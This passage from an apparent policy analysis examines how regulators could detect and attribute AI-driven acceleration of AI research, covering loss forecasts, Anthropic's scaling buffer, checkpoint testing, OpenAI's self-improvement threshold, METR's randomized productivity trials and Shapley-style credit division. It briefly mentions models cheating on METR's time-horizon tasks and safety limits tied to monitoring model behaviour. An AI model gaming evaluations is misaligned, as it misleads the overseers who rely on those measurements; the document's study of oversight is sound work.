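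L(C) = L₀ + a × C⁻ᵇ

C is training compute, and L₀ is the lowest loss any model can reach, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers estimate L₀, a and b from small runs and extend the curve to the large run.

Suppose three runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations give losses of 1.300, 1.140 and 1.012. The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.160 and the second by 0.128, which is 0.8 times as much. If that ratio holds, the next three reductions will be 0.102, 0.082 and 0.066, so a run of 10²⁷ operations should reach about 0.76. But if the third run had come out at 1.020, the ratio would be 0.75 and the forecast would be 0.81. More small runs would make the forecast more accurate, though forecasting for a run a thousand times larger would still magnify any error in their losses.

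The harder step is predicting abilities from loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the loss (which he calls log-perplexity) of the company's models on text they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. The two forecasts in the example, 0.76 and 0.81, fall on either side of 0.8.

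Pachocki, the chief scientist of a leading developer, stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development, making the same point. Since both agree on this, a regulator should not expect a forecast to name the abilities a new model will have.

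Loss also doesn't reflect improvements made after pre-training. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress in between came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A forecast of loss would therefore not have predicted the 2024 acceleration on the capability index. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies, because they use different training data and divide text into tokens differently. Comparisons within one company are more useful if it keeps the same test text.

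These forecasts are least reliable for the kind of jump that a rule on AI research assistance is meant to detect. A scaling curve extrapolates from a known training recipe, but Pachocki thinks AI could produce a great many new pre-training methods as soon as 2027. A developer can try a new method in small runs, but Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements show most of their benefit only at large scale.

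### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, relied on forecasting through a "6x scaling buffer". This safety margin was meant to ensure that a model testing below a dangerous level would stay below it even if effective compute grew sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish the buffer. It could not predict the margin confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

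In the same update, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because it had finished one round three days late and wanted to avoid rushed testing. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes ln 6 / ln 35 of a year, or about six months, so a developer that tested exactly on schedule could use up the whole buffer between tests. If its pace doubled, it would use up the buffer in three months, halfway to the next test.

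Two years later, companies are again proposing tests before training, though with less emphasis on prediction. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes principles for legislation, one of which would require a risk assessment before every training run, before internal use and before release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, and the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

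OpenAI's proposal is easier to apply than a forecast of the capability gain because it concerns safeguards that already exist. It does not contain an attribution test, since a developer would reach the limit at the same loss whether it got there with chips, people or AI. It could still supplement a threshold on AI assistance.

### Testing at checkpoints

Anthropic tests several snapshots, which are copies of a model saved during training, and bases its final judgement on the release candidates and on the trend during training. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before giving staff wide access.

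That review was meant to prevent damage to the company's own systems, but a rule on AI research assistance should also require testing before internal use. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so the model could already have contributed to its successor before a test on announcement day.

Testing a checkpoint also partly avoids the backward-looking problem, because evaluators can test the new model's research ability before it has contributed anything. Outside testers gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview a machine learning task whose solution nobody had published. It found four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to find, test and implement those four. They also noted that the task was unusually easy to check, and that a severe time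 limit meant the result understated what the model could do.

The time limit illustrates the main weakness of testing at checkpoints, which is that thorough tests take weeks and training continues in the meantime. Anthropic ran its slowest biological tests on an earlier checkpoint, then compared automated scores to confirm that the final model had similar abilities. A regulator could do the same. But a checkpoint from pre-training has not yet learned to reason at length, so it will look weaker than the finished model unless the developer first gives it a short version of the later training.

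Developers can also delay their largest run while they train and evaluate smaller ones. OpenAI did this in August 2026 with its largest planned reinforcement learning run, to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier run of this kind. A legislature could require that documentation to include a forecast of the capability gain, updated at each checkpoint.

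### Waiting for proof

Checking after training gives the best evidence but leaves the least time to act on it. OpenAI's lagging indicator is met only after the company has sustained five times its 2024 pace of progress for "several months". If a model generation takes four weeks and "several" means three, the company completes about three generations before the indicator is met. Those three months would produce as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace.

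*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* takes "several" to mean six months and puts the accumulated progress at roughly three years, though the exact figure is 30 months. Both figures assume that the developer jumps straight from its normal pace to five times that pace. If it instead speeds up steadily over a year, it makes about 36 months of progress before the six months begin.

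OpenAI has good reason to want some delay, since one quick release can be a fluke, but statistical noise does not justify waiting several months to confirm a fivefold speedup. With scores as noisy as the baseline calculation assumed, a doubled rate of progress takes about five months to detect, but a fivefold rate takes only about five weeks. If OpenAI required two generations in a row at the fivefold rate, it could confirm the speedup in eight weeks, during which models would make as much progress as in ten months at the 2024 pace.

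Another defence of OpenAI's wording is that the lagging indicator was not meant to be the first warning. OpenAI describes the High level as an earlier milestone, by which it will need to have made significant progress on safety research, operations and security. A late warning would be less dangerous if OpenAI had done that work. However, the only safeguards the framework lists at the High level are security controls.

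The critics would replace the indicator with a fixed limit. Development would halt once an independent body found that METR's 50% time horizon had reached two months. They chose two months because a good researcher without AI needs about that long to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, will accept. They acknowledge the number is somewhat arbitrary. When they wrote, they hoped the limit was about two years away.

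The critics' proposal has an advantage over OpenAI's indicator, because a model's time horizon can be measured before its developer uses it to build a successor. But the critics' limit of two months of full-time work is hard to measure, since it is roughly 350 hours, more than 20 times METR's 16-hour limit for reliable results. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed only in how METR scored cheating, but the highest was close to the critics' limit and the lowest was five doublings below it. METR's longer tasks help, but an order to stop training would still depend on how cheating is scored.

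The limit would also apply regardless of cause, so the proposal is a cap on capability rather than a threshold on AI assistance. It would work better as a trigger for close scrutiny than for a halt.

### Forecast, then confirm

A two-stage rule can use a weak forecast while limiting its consequences. Before a training run, the developer files a forecast of the gain and evidence about who or what produced the new methods. Much of that evidence exists by then, because people and AI agents devise the pre-training recipe before the run. If the forecast range reaches the threshold, light conditions apply, such as extra checkpoints, an outside evaluator and limits on using the new model for research. The regulator can order a halt only after measuring the gain and completing the attribution test.

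To illustrate what each stage adds, suppose that 10 of 100 training runs would produce a real AI-driven acceleration. The forecast flags 80% of those 10 runs and wrongly flags 30% of the other 90. The later measurement detects 90% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm on 5% of ordinary runs. The two tests make their errors independently.

| Rule for ordering a halt | Real accelerations caught, of 10 | Ordinary runs halted, of 90 |
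|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 8 | 27 |
| Measurement of every finished model | 9 | 4 or 5 |
| Both must agree | 7 | 1 |

Only 8 of the 35 runs flagged by the forecast, or 23%, are real accelerations. Acting on a flag is worthwhile when the probability that it is real exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the harm from acting needlessly and M is the harm from missing a real acceleration. Suppose missing a real acceleration does 20 units of harm, needless conditions do 1 and a needless halt does 10. The regulator should then impose conditions above about 5% and order a halt above 33%. A forecast flag alone therefore justifies conditions but not a halt. If the measurement confirms the flag, the probability rises to about 84%, which justifies both.

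The regulator should also measure models that the forecast did not flag. With these numbers, an unflagged model that fails the later test has a 36% chance of being a true positive. That is barely enough to justify a halt, so it would be sensible to measure the model again before ordering one.

Anthropic's recent delay gives an idea of what F might be in practice. In November 2026 it postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. It set the company back somewhat less than its length suggests, because smaller-scale research continued, as UA.News reports. A needless halt would probably set the company back more than a delay it had planned, especially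 if competitors kept going.

The faster a developer is progressing, the more harm a late detection does. If a developer works at five times its normal speed for six months before anyone notices, it gains an extra two years of progress and a much better AI assistant for the next round of research.

Light conditions may have to last the roughly five months it takes to confirm a doubling. They should therefore place little burden on the developer, or it will have a strong reason to forecast low. The regulator can discourage low forecasts by comparing each one with the measured result, and widening the range for any developer whose results repeatedly exceed its forecasts. By the time the measurement confirms an acceleration, the new model already exists, but the regulator can still bar its use in developing its successor.

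## Collecting counterfactual evidence: randomized trials of AI assistance

A regulator who must complete the attribution test before ordering a halt needs to know how the developer's work would have gone without AI. Nobody can observe this for a single task. An engineer who fixes a fault in three hours with an AI assistant can't go back and fix it for the first time without one. Comparing her with a colleague who works without AI is unreliable, because he may be slower anyway or may get the harder faults.

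Random assignment solves the problem for groups of tasks. Suppose a team lists 200 tasks, tosses a coin for each and uses AI only on the heads. Hard tasks and dull ones will land in both piles in roughly equal numbers, so AI is the only plausible explanation for a difference in average time that is too large to be luck. Researchers can express that difference as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

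If tasks average 1.6 hours with AI and 2 hours without it, S, the relative change in average time per task, is −20%. The team has to list the tasks before randomly assigning them to be done with or without AI, because AI can change how engineers divide up their work as well as how long it takes. An engineer with an assistant might split one job into three small ones, which would lower her average time per task even if she got no more done.

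### Slower, but convinced they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

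Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after they finished they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists who read a description of the trial predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

Models have improved so much since then that the 19% slowdown is out of date. The gap between belief and measurement still matters, because staff opinion is much of the evidence a developer can offer about its own work. The programmers thought that tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the true figure was 119%, so their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5. METR cited the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers when it criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Counting output would also have been misleading, because the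 programmers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour of work on the tasks that allowed AI.

Earlier trials had found large gains. In one, programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Google tested nearly 100 of its engineers on a more realistic task and estimated a 21% speedup, according to Engineering Enablement's *How much does AI impact development speed?* Outside programming, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports that an AI agent made administrators 43% faster at managing the rules on who can log in to a company's systems.

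Each of the three trials gave all its participants the same self-contained tasks. METR's programmers instead worked on projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and that they already knew very well, and Becker and colleagues found evidence that both the size and the familiarity contributed to the slowdown. An AI company's engineers maintain a large codebase that they know well and also write a lot of throwaway code for experiments, so neither set of results transfers to them directly.

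### When nobody will work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, but the design started to fail. METR (2026) collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger.

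Developers no longer wanted to give up AI for half their tasks. Some refused to take part, and METR had probably made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were not submitting some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without, and another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Participants who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble estimating how long each task had taken.

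A trial can miss most of AI's effect if developers withhold even a few tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, seven would take 9 hours each and the other three would take 2 hours each, cutting the total from 100 hours to 69, or by 31%. If she withholds the three tasks that benefit most, the measured cut is from 70 hours to 63, or 10%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) explores how much this selection might matter by adjusting for differences between tasks and between developers. The adjusted speedup is 20%, compared with about 6% overall. The author does not offer 20% as a best guess, having deliberately chosen values that lean high. This kind of adjustment also cannot estimate the effect of AI on tasks that nobody submitted.

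METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The last option removes the temptation to hold back particular tasks, but it would deter even more volunteers. An AI company is in a better position than METR because it can require its staff to take part and switch off their access to its own models.

But a company may have little AI-free work left to measure. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, found AI use in 713 of the 739 research and development tasks for which staff gave a clear answer. Staff could also mark a task as infeasible without AI. S is undefined for such a task, since there is no time without AI to divide by. A regulator would therefore do better to compare the newest model with the previous one than with no AI.

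### Trials on machine-learning research

Researchers often have to rebuild someone else's experiment before improving on it. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomized trial of this work. Five co-authors tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers. They made 25 attempts by hand and 25 with an AI agent running GPT-5.4, each limited to three hours. The attempts by hand lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent.

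The true ratio is probably higher, because five of the attempts by hand hit the time limit and none of the attempts with the agent did. The agent did essentially all the work in 19 of the 25 attempts that used it. It helped most with setting up software and running code. The trial measured time but not whether the reproductions were correct, and its five participants are too few to represent researchers in general.

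The evidence on open-ended research is much less favourable to AI, though it does not come from a randomized trial. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model calls, according to R&D World. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, although the agents had done all the engineering.

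A trial that contained only tasks like reproducing a paper could therefore show a doubling of speed at a company whose research is limited by the quality of its ideas. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend covering a wider range of research tasks and comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The AI-only group matters for a clause about automation, like Anthropic's. In six clinical settings examined in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026), clinicians did better with AI than without it, but the AI did better still on its own. A trial that only compared clinicians with and without AI would have shown that the AI helped, but not that it did better alone.

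### From a faster task to a better model

Time savings from AI are hard to interpret because people with AI take on work they would not otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week on experiments that AI does not speed up, and the other 10 making plots. A plot takes her five hours by hand and half an hour with AI, so she used to make two a week and now makes 20. Her new week's work would take 130 hours by hand, which suggests that AI has multiplied her output by 3.25. But AI cuts the work she would have done without it from 40 hours to 31, a speedup of only 1.3 times.

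Each of the 18 extra plots is worth at least half an hour to her, since she makes them now, but less than five hours, since she didn't make them before. A trial that draws tasks from her new list counts each plot as worth the full five hours. METR (2026) studied time savings in transcripts of its own staff using coding agents and considers them a soft upper bound on the true uplift, partly for this reason.

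Short trials can err in the other direction, because people take time to learn to use a new tool. Over four weeks in August and September 2026, the typical number of agent actions per human prompt rose from 11 to 28.5 among 22 people working on Atria Dawn. A two-week trial at the start of that period would have measured a way of working that was already changing. On the other hand, AI-written code may take a lot of work to maintain, and a short trial would miss that too.

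The groups can also affect each other. If a team with the newest model writes a faster data-loading tool and a team without the model uses it, both speed up and the trial understates the effect. Shared chips cause the trial to overstate the effect, because teams with a better assistant launch more experiments, which lengthens the queue and slows the other teams. The gap then widens even if the company as a whole gains nothing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way participants influence each other. In an AI company, this means assigning whole teams, or groups of teams that share code, instead of tasks.

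Even an accurate measure of coding speed may be a poor guide to how much finished software developers produce. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, before and after they adopted AI tools. Coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but releases are closer than coding speed to what a regulator cares about.

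### A trial that a regulator could order

The trial has to run while the developer is using its newest model to build the next one, because nobody can randomize work that is already complete. Waiting until the successor passes the size test is too late, so the trial should be a routine part of releasing a model inside the company.

The easiest way to run such a trial is to randomize the order in which teams receive a new model. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of AI assistance, and one pointed out that companies often introduce new tools in phases anyway. A developer could give the newest model to half its research teams, chosen at random, while the others keep the previous model for 12 weeks.

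Both models would have to stay unchanged throughout the trial, because several interviewees did not clearly know when a provider had updated their model. Each team needs a fixed quota of chips, and the company has to block outside models as well as its own. The teams should list their projects in advance, including those they expect to do only if they get the new model, and reviewers who don't know which teams had it should judge the results.

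The number of teams in each group depends on the size of the effect that the regulator wants to detect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the natural logarithm of the uplift, and σ is how much the logarithm of output typically varies between similar teams. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter false-alarm rate of 0.5% for new causal claims, which raises the 1.96 to 2.81. If σ is 0.4, the formula gives:

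| Uplift from the newest model | Teams in total, 5% false-alarm rate | Teams in total, 0.5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 152 | 258 |
| 1.5× | 32 | 52 |
| 2× | 12 | 18 |

The value of σ is a guess, and n grows with its square. If σ were 0.8, detecting a 1.5-fold uplift would take 124 teams instead of 32. A value that high is quite possible for research, where one team may find an important method while ten equally good teams find nothing. A trial at a large developer can reliably detect a doubling, but not a 20% improvement.

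The main drawback of such a trial is lost work. If the newest model raises output 1.5-fold, a team without it produces a third less. If 16 of 32 teams go without it for 12 weeks, the company loses a sixth of its research output over that period, or about two weeks' worth. A company with 41 teams could get the same precision by withholding the model from only 11 of them, and would lose about one week's worth. Both losses are smaller than the six weeks by which Anthropic chose to postpone its next model's pre-training, though a developer with close competitors would still resent them. The trial would also last longer than the six weeks that Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview before its announcement. After a trial of AI in biology, METR (2026) likewise noted that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles.

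Trials of individual tasks are much cheaper. METR's 2025 confidence interval implies that σ is about 0.6 for two-hour tasks, so detecting a 20% cut in time takes about 230 tasks. At $150 an hour, that costs about $69,000.

The regulator could also avoid interfering with the company's work and have independent engineers redo a random sample of completed tasks without the newest model. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* proposes this kind of replay and a formula for choosing which tasks to redo. Because the regulator draws the tasks from the company's records, staff can't hold any back. However, the sample contains work people chose to do with AI, so it would overstate the uplift in the same way as the researcher's 20 plots. The independent engineers would also be slower simply because they don't know the codebase.

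### What the results can establish

A small effect would be the most useful result for the attribution test. Suppose 32 teams take part and the estimated uplift is 1.05. With σ at 0.4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.4. If the developer's overall progress doubled in the same period, the regulator could be fairly confident that the newest model's help was not the main cause. This conclusion assumes that the trial counted any research that AI agents did without a team, and that the teams without the model did not benefit from it indirectly.

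If a trial estimated that AI assistance doubled research output, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.6 times, a regulator could reject the claim that AI made no difference. But doubling research output may not double the rate of progress if chips are scarce.

The trial also measures only the newest model's gain over the previous one, whereas Anthropic's clause uses a baseline without significant AI contributions. If five successive models each raised output 1.3-fold, their combined uplift would be 1.3⁵, or about 3.7. A regulator could estimate this by multiplying the results of five trials, but the errors would compound, giving an interval of about 2 to 7.

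A developer could also test whether the newest model helps more when teams have more chips by separately randomizing which teams get extra chips. Suppose teams complete an average of 10 projects with neither the newest model nor extra chips, 13 with only the model, 12 with only the chips, and 18 with both. The model then adds 3 projects when chips are scarce and 6 when they are plentiful. Measuring the difference between those two gains as precisely as the model's average effect takes about four times as many teams, so only the largest developers could attempt it.

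## Dividing a gain among AI, people and compute

In the imagined trial that varied both access to the newest model and the supply of chips, teams finished 10 projects with neither, 13 with only the model, 12 with only the extra chips and 18 with both. Of the 8 extra projects, the model alone adds 3 and the chips alone add 2. The other 3 appear only when a team has both, and the data don't determine how to divide them between the model and the chips.

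If the regulator credits each input with the gain that would be lost without it, the joint projects are counted twice, just as the claims for AI and compute in the running example added up to 23 points out of a gain of 20. The regulator could instead count only what each input adds by itself, but then no input gets credit for the joint projects.

### One gain, several divisions

The same problem arises in formulas for the pace of progress. Let R be a developer's research output and C its compute for experiments, both set to 1 before the change, and suppose the two count equally:

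progress = √(R × C)

If compute doubles and AI multiplies research output by 4, progress rises to √(2 × 4), or about 2.83, times its old pace, a gain of 1.83 times that pace. Without AI, progress would have risen to √2, or about 1.41, times its old pace. Without the extra compute, it would have risen to √4, or 2, times its old pace.

| Way of assigning credit | AI | Compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
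| But-for share: what disappears when this input goes and the other stays | 77% | 45% | 123% |
| What this input adds when it comes first | 55% | 23% | 77% |
| Shapley share: the average over both orders | 66% | 34% | 100% |

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley share in the 1950s to divide joint winnings among cooperating players. An input's share is the average amount it adds to the gain when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The shares always add up to the whole gain, and two inputs that contribute identically get identical shares. The totals here differ slightly from the sums of the shares because the shares are rounded.

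How far these answers diverge depends on how badly each input needs the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If chips become 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimises its costs will raise its chips per researcher by σ%. A value above 1 means that the two are substitutes, and a value below 1 means that they are complements. The general formula, with equal weights, is

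progress = (½R^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

At σ = 1 this becomes the square root above. At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and progress rises to 1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5/2), or 2.67. AI accounts for 36% of the gain if it is added first and 80% if it is added last. Its Shapley share is 58%.

Including people as a third factor raises the number of possible orders from two to six, but the arithmetic is no harder. Suppose the developer with the square-root formula also hires a third more researchers, which raises research output by a third. Progress reaches 3.27, and the Shapley shares are 58% for AI, 30% for compute and the remaining 12 or 13% for staff.

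The Shapley share gives a single number, but three choices go into it.

The shares depend partly on how the inputs are grouped. If a gain appears only when AI, chips and staff are all present, each gets a third of the credit. If the regulator lists coding agents and experiment-running agents as separate inputs, there are four inputs with a quarter each, and AI's combined share rises to half, although nothing in the laboratory has changed.

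The split also depends on what it means to remove an input. In the example, removing compute takes the developer back to last year's chips, but removing AI takes it back to having no AI at all. If last year's models had already doubled research output, this year's improvement only doubled it again. Compared with last year, both inputs have doubled, so each gets half the credit for the year's gain.

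The third choice is how to estimate gains in situations that nobody observed. The developer whose model gained 20 index points would have gained 10 without AI and 7 without the extra compute. Calculating a Shapley share also requires the gain with neither AI nor the extra compute. If that is 4 points, AI adds 3 when it comes first and 10 when it comes last, so its share is the average, 6.5 points. Compute gets 9.5, and everything else gets the remaining 4. If the developer would have gained nothing with neither, AI's share is 8.5 points. The trial of teams provides the gain with neither for projects, but no trial provides it for a finished model.

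### Growth accounting and what it leaves over

For decades, economists have used a method called growth accounting to divide economic growth among its causes. They multiply the growth of each input by its weight in production, add up the results, and subtract the total from the growth of output. The remainder is often called the Solow residual, after Robert Solow, the economist who made the method standard in the 1950s. Economists commonly interpret it as technological progress, but it includes everything the inputs do not explain, such as measurement error.

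The weights come from budgets. A company that got more research from its last dollar of chips than from its last dollar of salaries would move money towards chips until the two were equal. At that point, as Cunningham and colleagues show, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. So

growth in research effort = sum of (share of spending × growth of the input)

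where growth is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new amount and the old. Here is a made-up year at a developer that triples its algorithmic efficiency:

| Input | Share of spending | Growth over the year | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30% | A third more (0.288) | 0.086 |
| Compute for experiments | 60% | Doubled (0.693) | 0.416 |
| Compute for running AI agents | 10% | Tenfold (2.303) | 0.230 |
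| Total research effort | 100% | | 0.732 |

Tripling efficiency is a gain of ln 3, or 1.099, in log terms. If efficiency rises one for one with research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues assume in their rough calculation, the inputs explain 0.732 of that 1.099. AI accounts for 21% of the gain, experiments for 38% and staff for 8%, which leaves 33% unexplained.

Much of AI's contribution can end up in that remainder, which makes it a serious gap for a rule about AI assistance. The table includes how much compute the agents used but not how much better they became. Cunningham and colleagues suggest treating a more capable model as if it were more copies of the old one. On the estimates they cite, an assistant that improved by 10 index points would add between 0.15 and 0.30 to research effort in this example. AI's share would then be 35% to 48%, and the residual 20% to 6%. Those estimates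 combine two studies that used different tasks and older models, so the range is probably too narrow.

Rapid change also makes the weights hard to choose. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Suppose such a share rises from 0.1% of research spending to 10%. AI's contribution then raises research effort by about 0.5% using the starting weight, 58% using the final weight, and 26% using the average of the two. Statisticians usually use the average, which is sensible when weights drift slowly, but here it is only a compromise between estimates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

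No company publishes what it spends on running AI for its own research. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of people, how they allocate compute, and their researcher headcount, and that governments set up confidential reporting for some of these figures. A regulator could not do growth accounting without these figures. The records would also be some evidence of what each input was worth, since a budget reflects what managers believed when they were spending real money. They would mislead wherever the company could not buy what it wanted. If chips are rationed, for example, their share of spending understates what an extra chip is worth.

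Growth accounting uses logarithms, so AI's share of the gain is the same whichever input is counted first. With the square-root formula, the logarithm of progress is ½ ln 4 + ½ ln 2, and AI's share is two-thirds. That share still depends on the weights. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one-third on research output and two-thirds on compute, AI's fourfold increase in research output and the doubling of compute each contribute half.

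Logarithms separate the shares only when σ is 1. At σ = 0.5, AI accounts for 48% of the logarithm of progress if it is counted first and 71% if it is counted last, a narrower range than before. Other formulas leave the same joint part on any scale. In the running example, the index is roughly logarithmic in compute, yet the gains claimed for AI and compute add up to more than the total, which suggests that the two inputs depend on each other more than they would in a simple product.

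Growth accounting has produced a usable figure for one division of a gain, between training compute and better methods. Effective compute is defined as the product of the two. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses estimates that training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and methods improved about 3.6-fold, which credits methods with 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons (interval 31% to 71%). Two alternative sources give 40% and 52%. The methods' share still combines the contributions of people, AI agents and the chips on which both ran their experiments.

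### Amdahl's law and the slowest step

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job permits. If a fraction p of the time speeds up s-fold, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Anthropic, for example, has found that human code review is a bottleneck. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026).

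If a code change used to take six hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to half an hour, that is a 12-fold speedup on three-quarters of the job. The whole change now takes 2.5 hours instead of 8, a 3.2-fold speedup. Even if writing took no time, the two hours of review would limit the overall speedup to 4-fold.

Improving review has meanwhile become more valuable. Before AI sped up the writing, a tool that halved review time would have cut the job from 8 hours to 7, or by an eighth. Now the same tool cuts it from 2.5 hours to 1.5, or by 40%. If the company gets that saving by hiring more reviewers, a but-for calculation will give people a lot of credit for a gain that is this large only because AI sped up the writing. If it uses an AI reviewer instead, AI gets credit for both the faster writing and the faster review. Anthropic already has an automated Claude reviewer check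 every proposed change. A retrospective analysis found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so the company still has reason to keep human reviewers.

Amdahl's formula is the same calculation as in the σ = 0.5 example. If a job spends half its time on each of two steps, and one becomes four times as fast and the other twice as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.5/4 + 0.5/2), or 2.67. Compute was the constraint in the σ = 0.5 example, and much of the argument about AI research is over whether compute will limit it the way code review limits work at Anthropic.

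### Whether researchers can stand in for chips

More or better researchers might save compute by choosing experiments carefully, running them at small scale and stopping the bad ones early. But if every idea eventually needs a big run to test it, extra researchers would soon be waiting for compute. The value of σ for research labour and compute depends on which of these is closer to the truth.

The only direct estimates of σ come from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured how much each company's compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to labour. The slope of that relationship, σ, was 2.58 (standard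 error 0.34). On this evidence, researchers and chips substitute for each other easily.

Their second calculation replaced research compute with the number of experiments the company could run at the scale of its largest model. It gave an estimate of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Negative values are impossible in their economic model, so they read the result as zero, meaning that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The two results differ because computing got much cheaper while frontier models grew even faster, so the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages did. Companies still shifted their spending towards compute. If the relevant input is raw compute, this suggests that it can substitute for researchers, because companies bought more of it as it became cheaper. If the input is frontier experiments, companies spent more on them as they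 became more expensive, which suggests that researchers can't replace them.

The data are limited. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not alter the estimated slope, but a ratio that changed over the decade would matter a great deal. The second estimate is particularly sensitive to this, because a fixed ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changed. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

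They call their results qualitatively similar across several checks, which slightly overstates the agreement. Restricting the data to 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. Changing how they calculate compute prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which is below 1 and so implies complements rather than substitutes.

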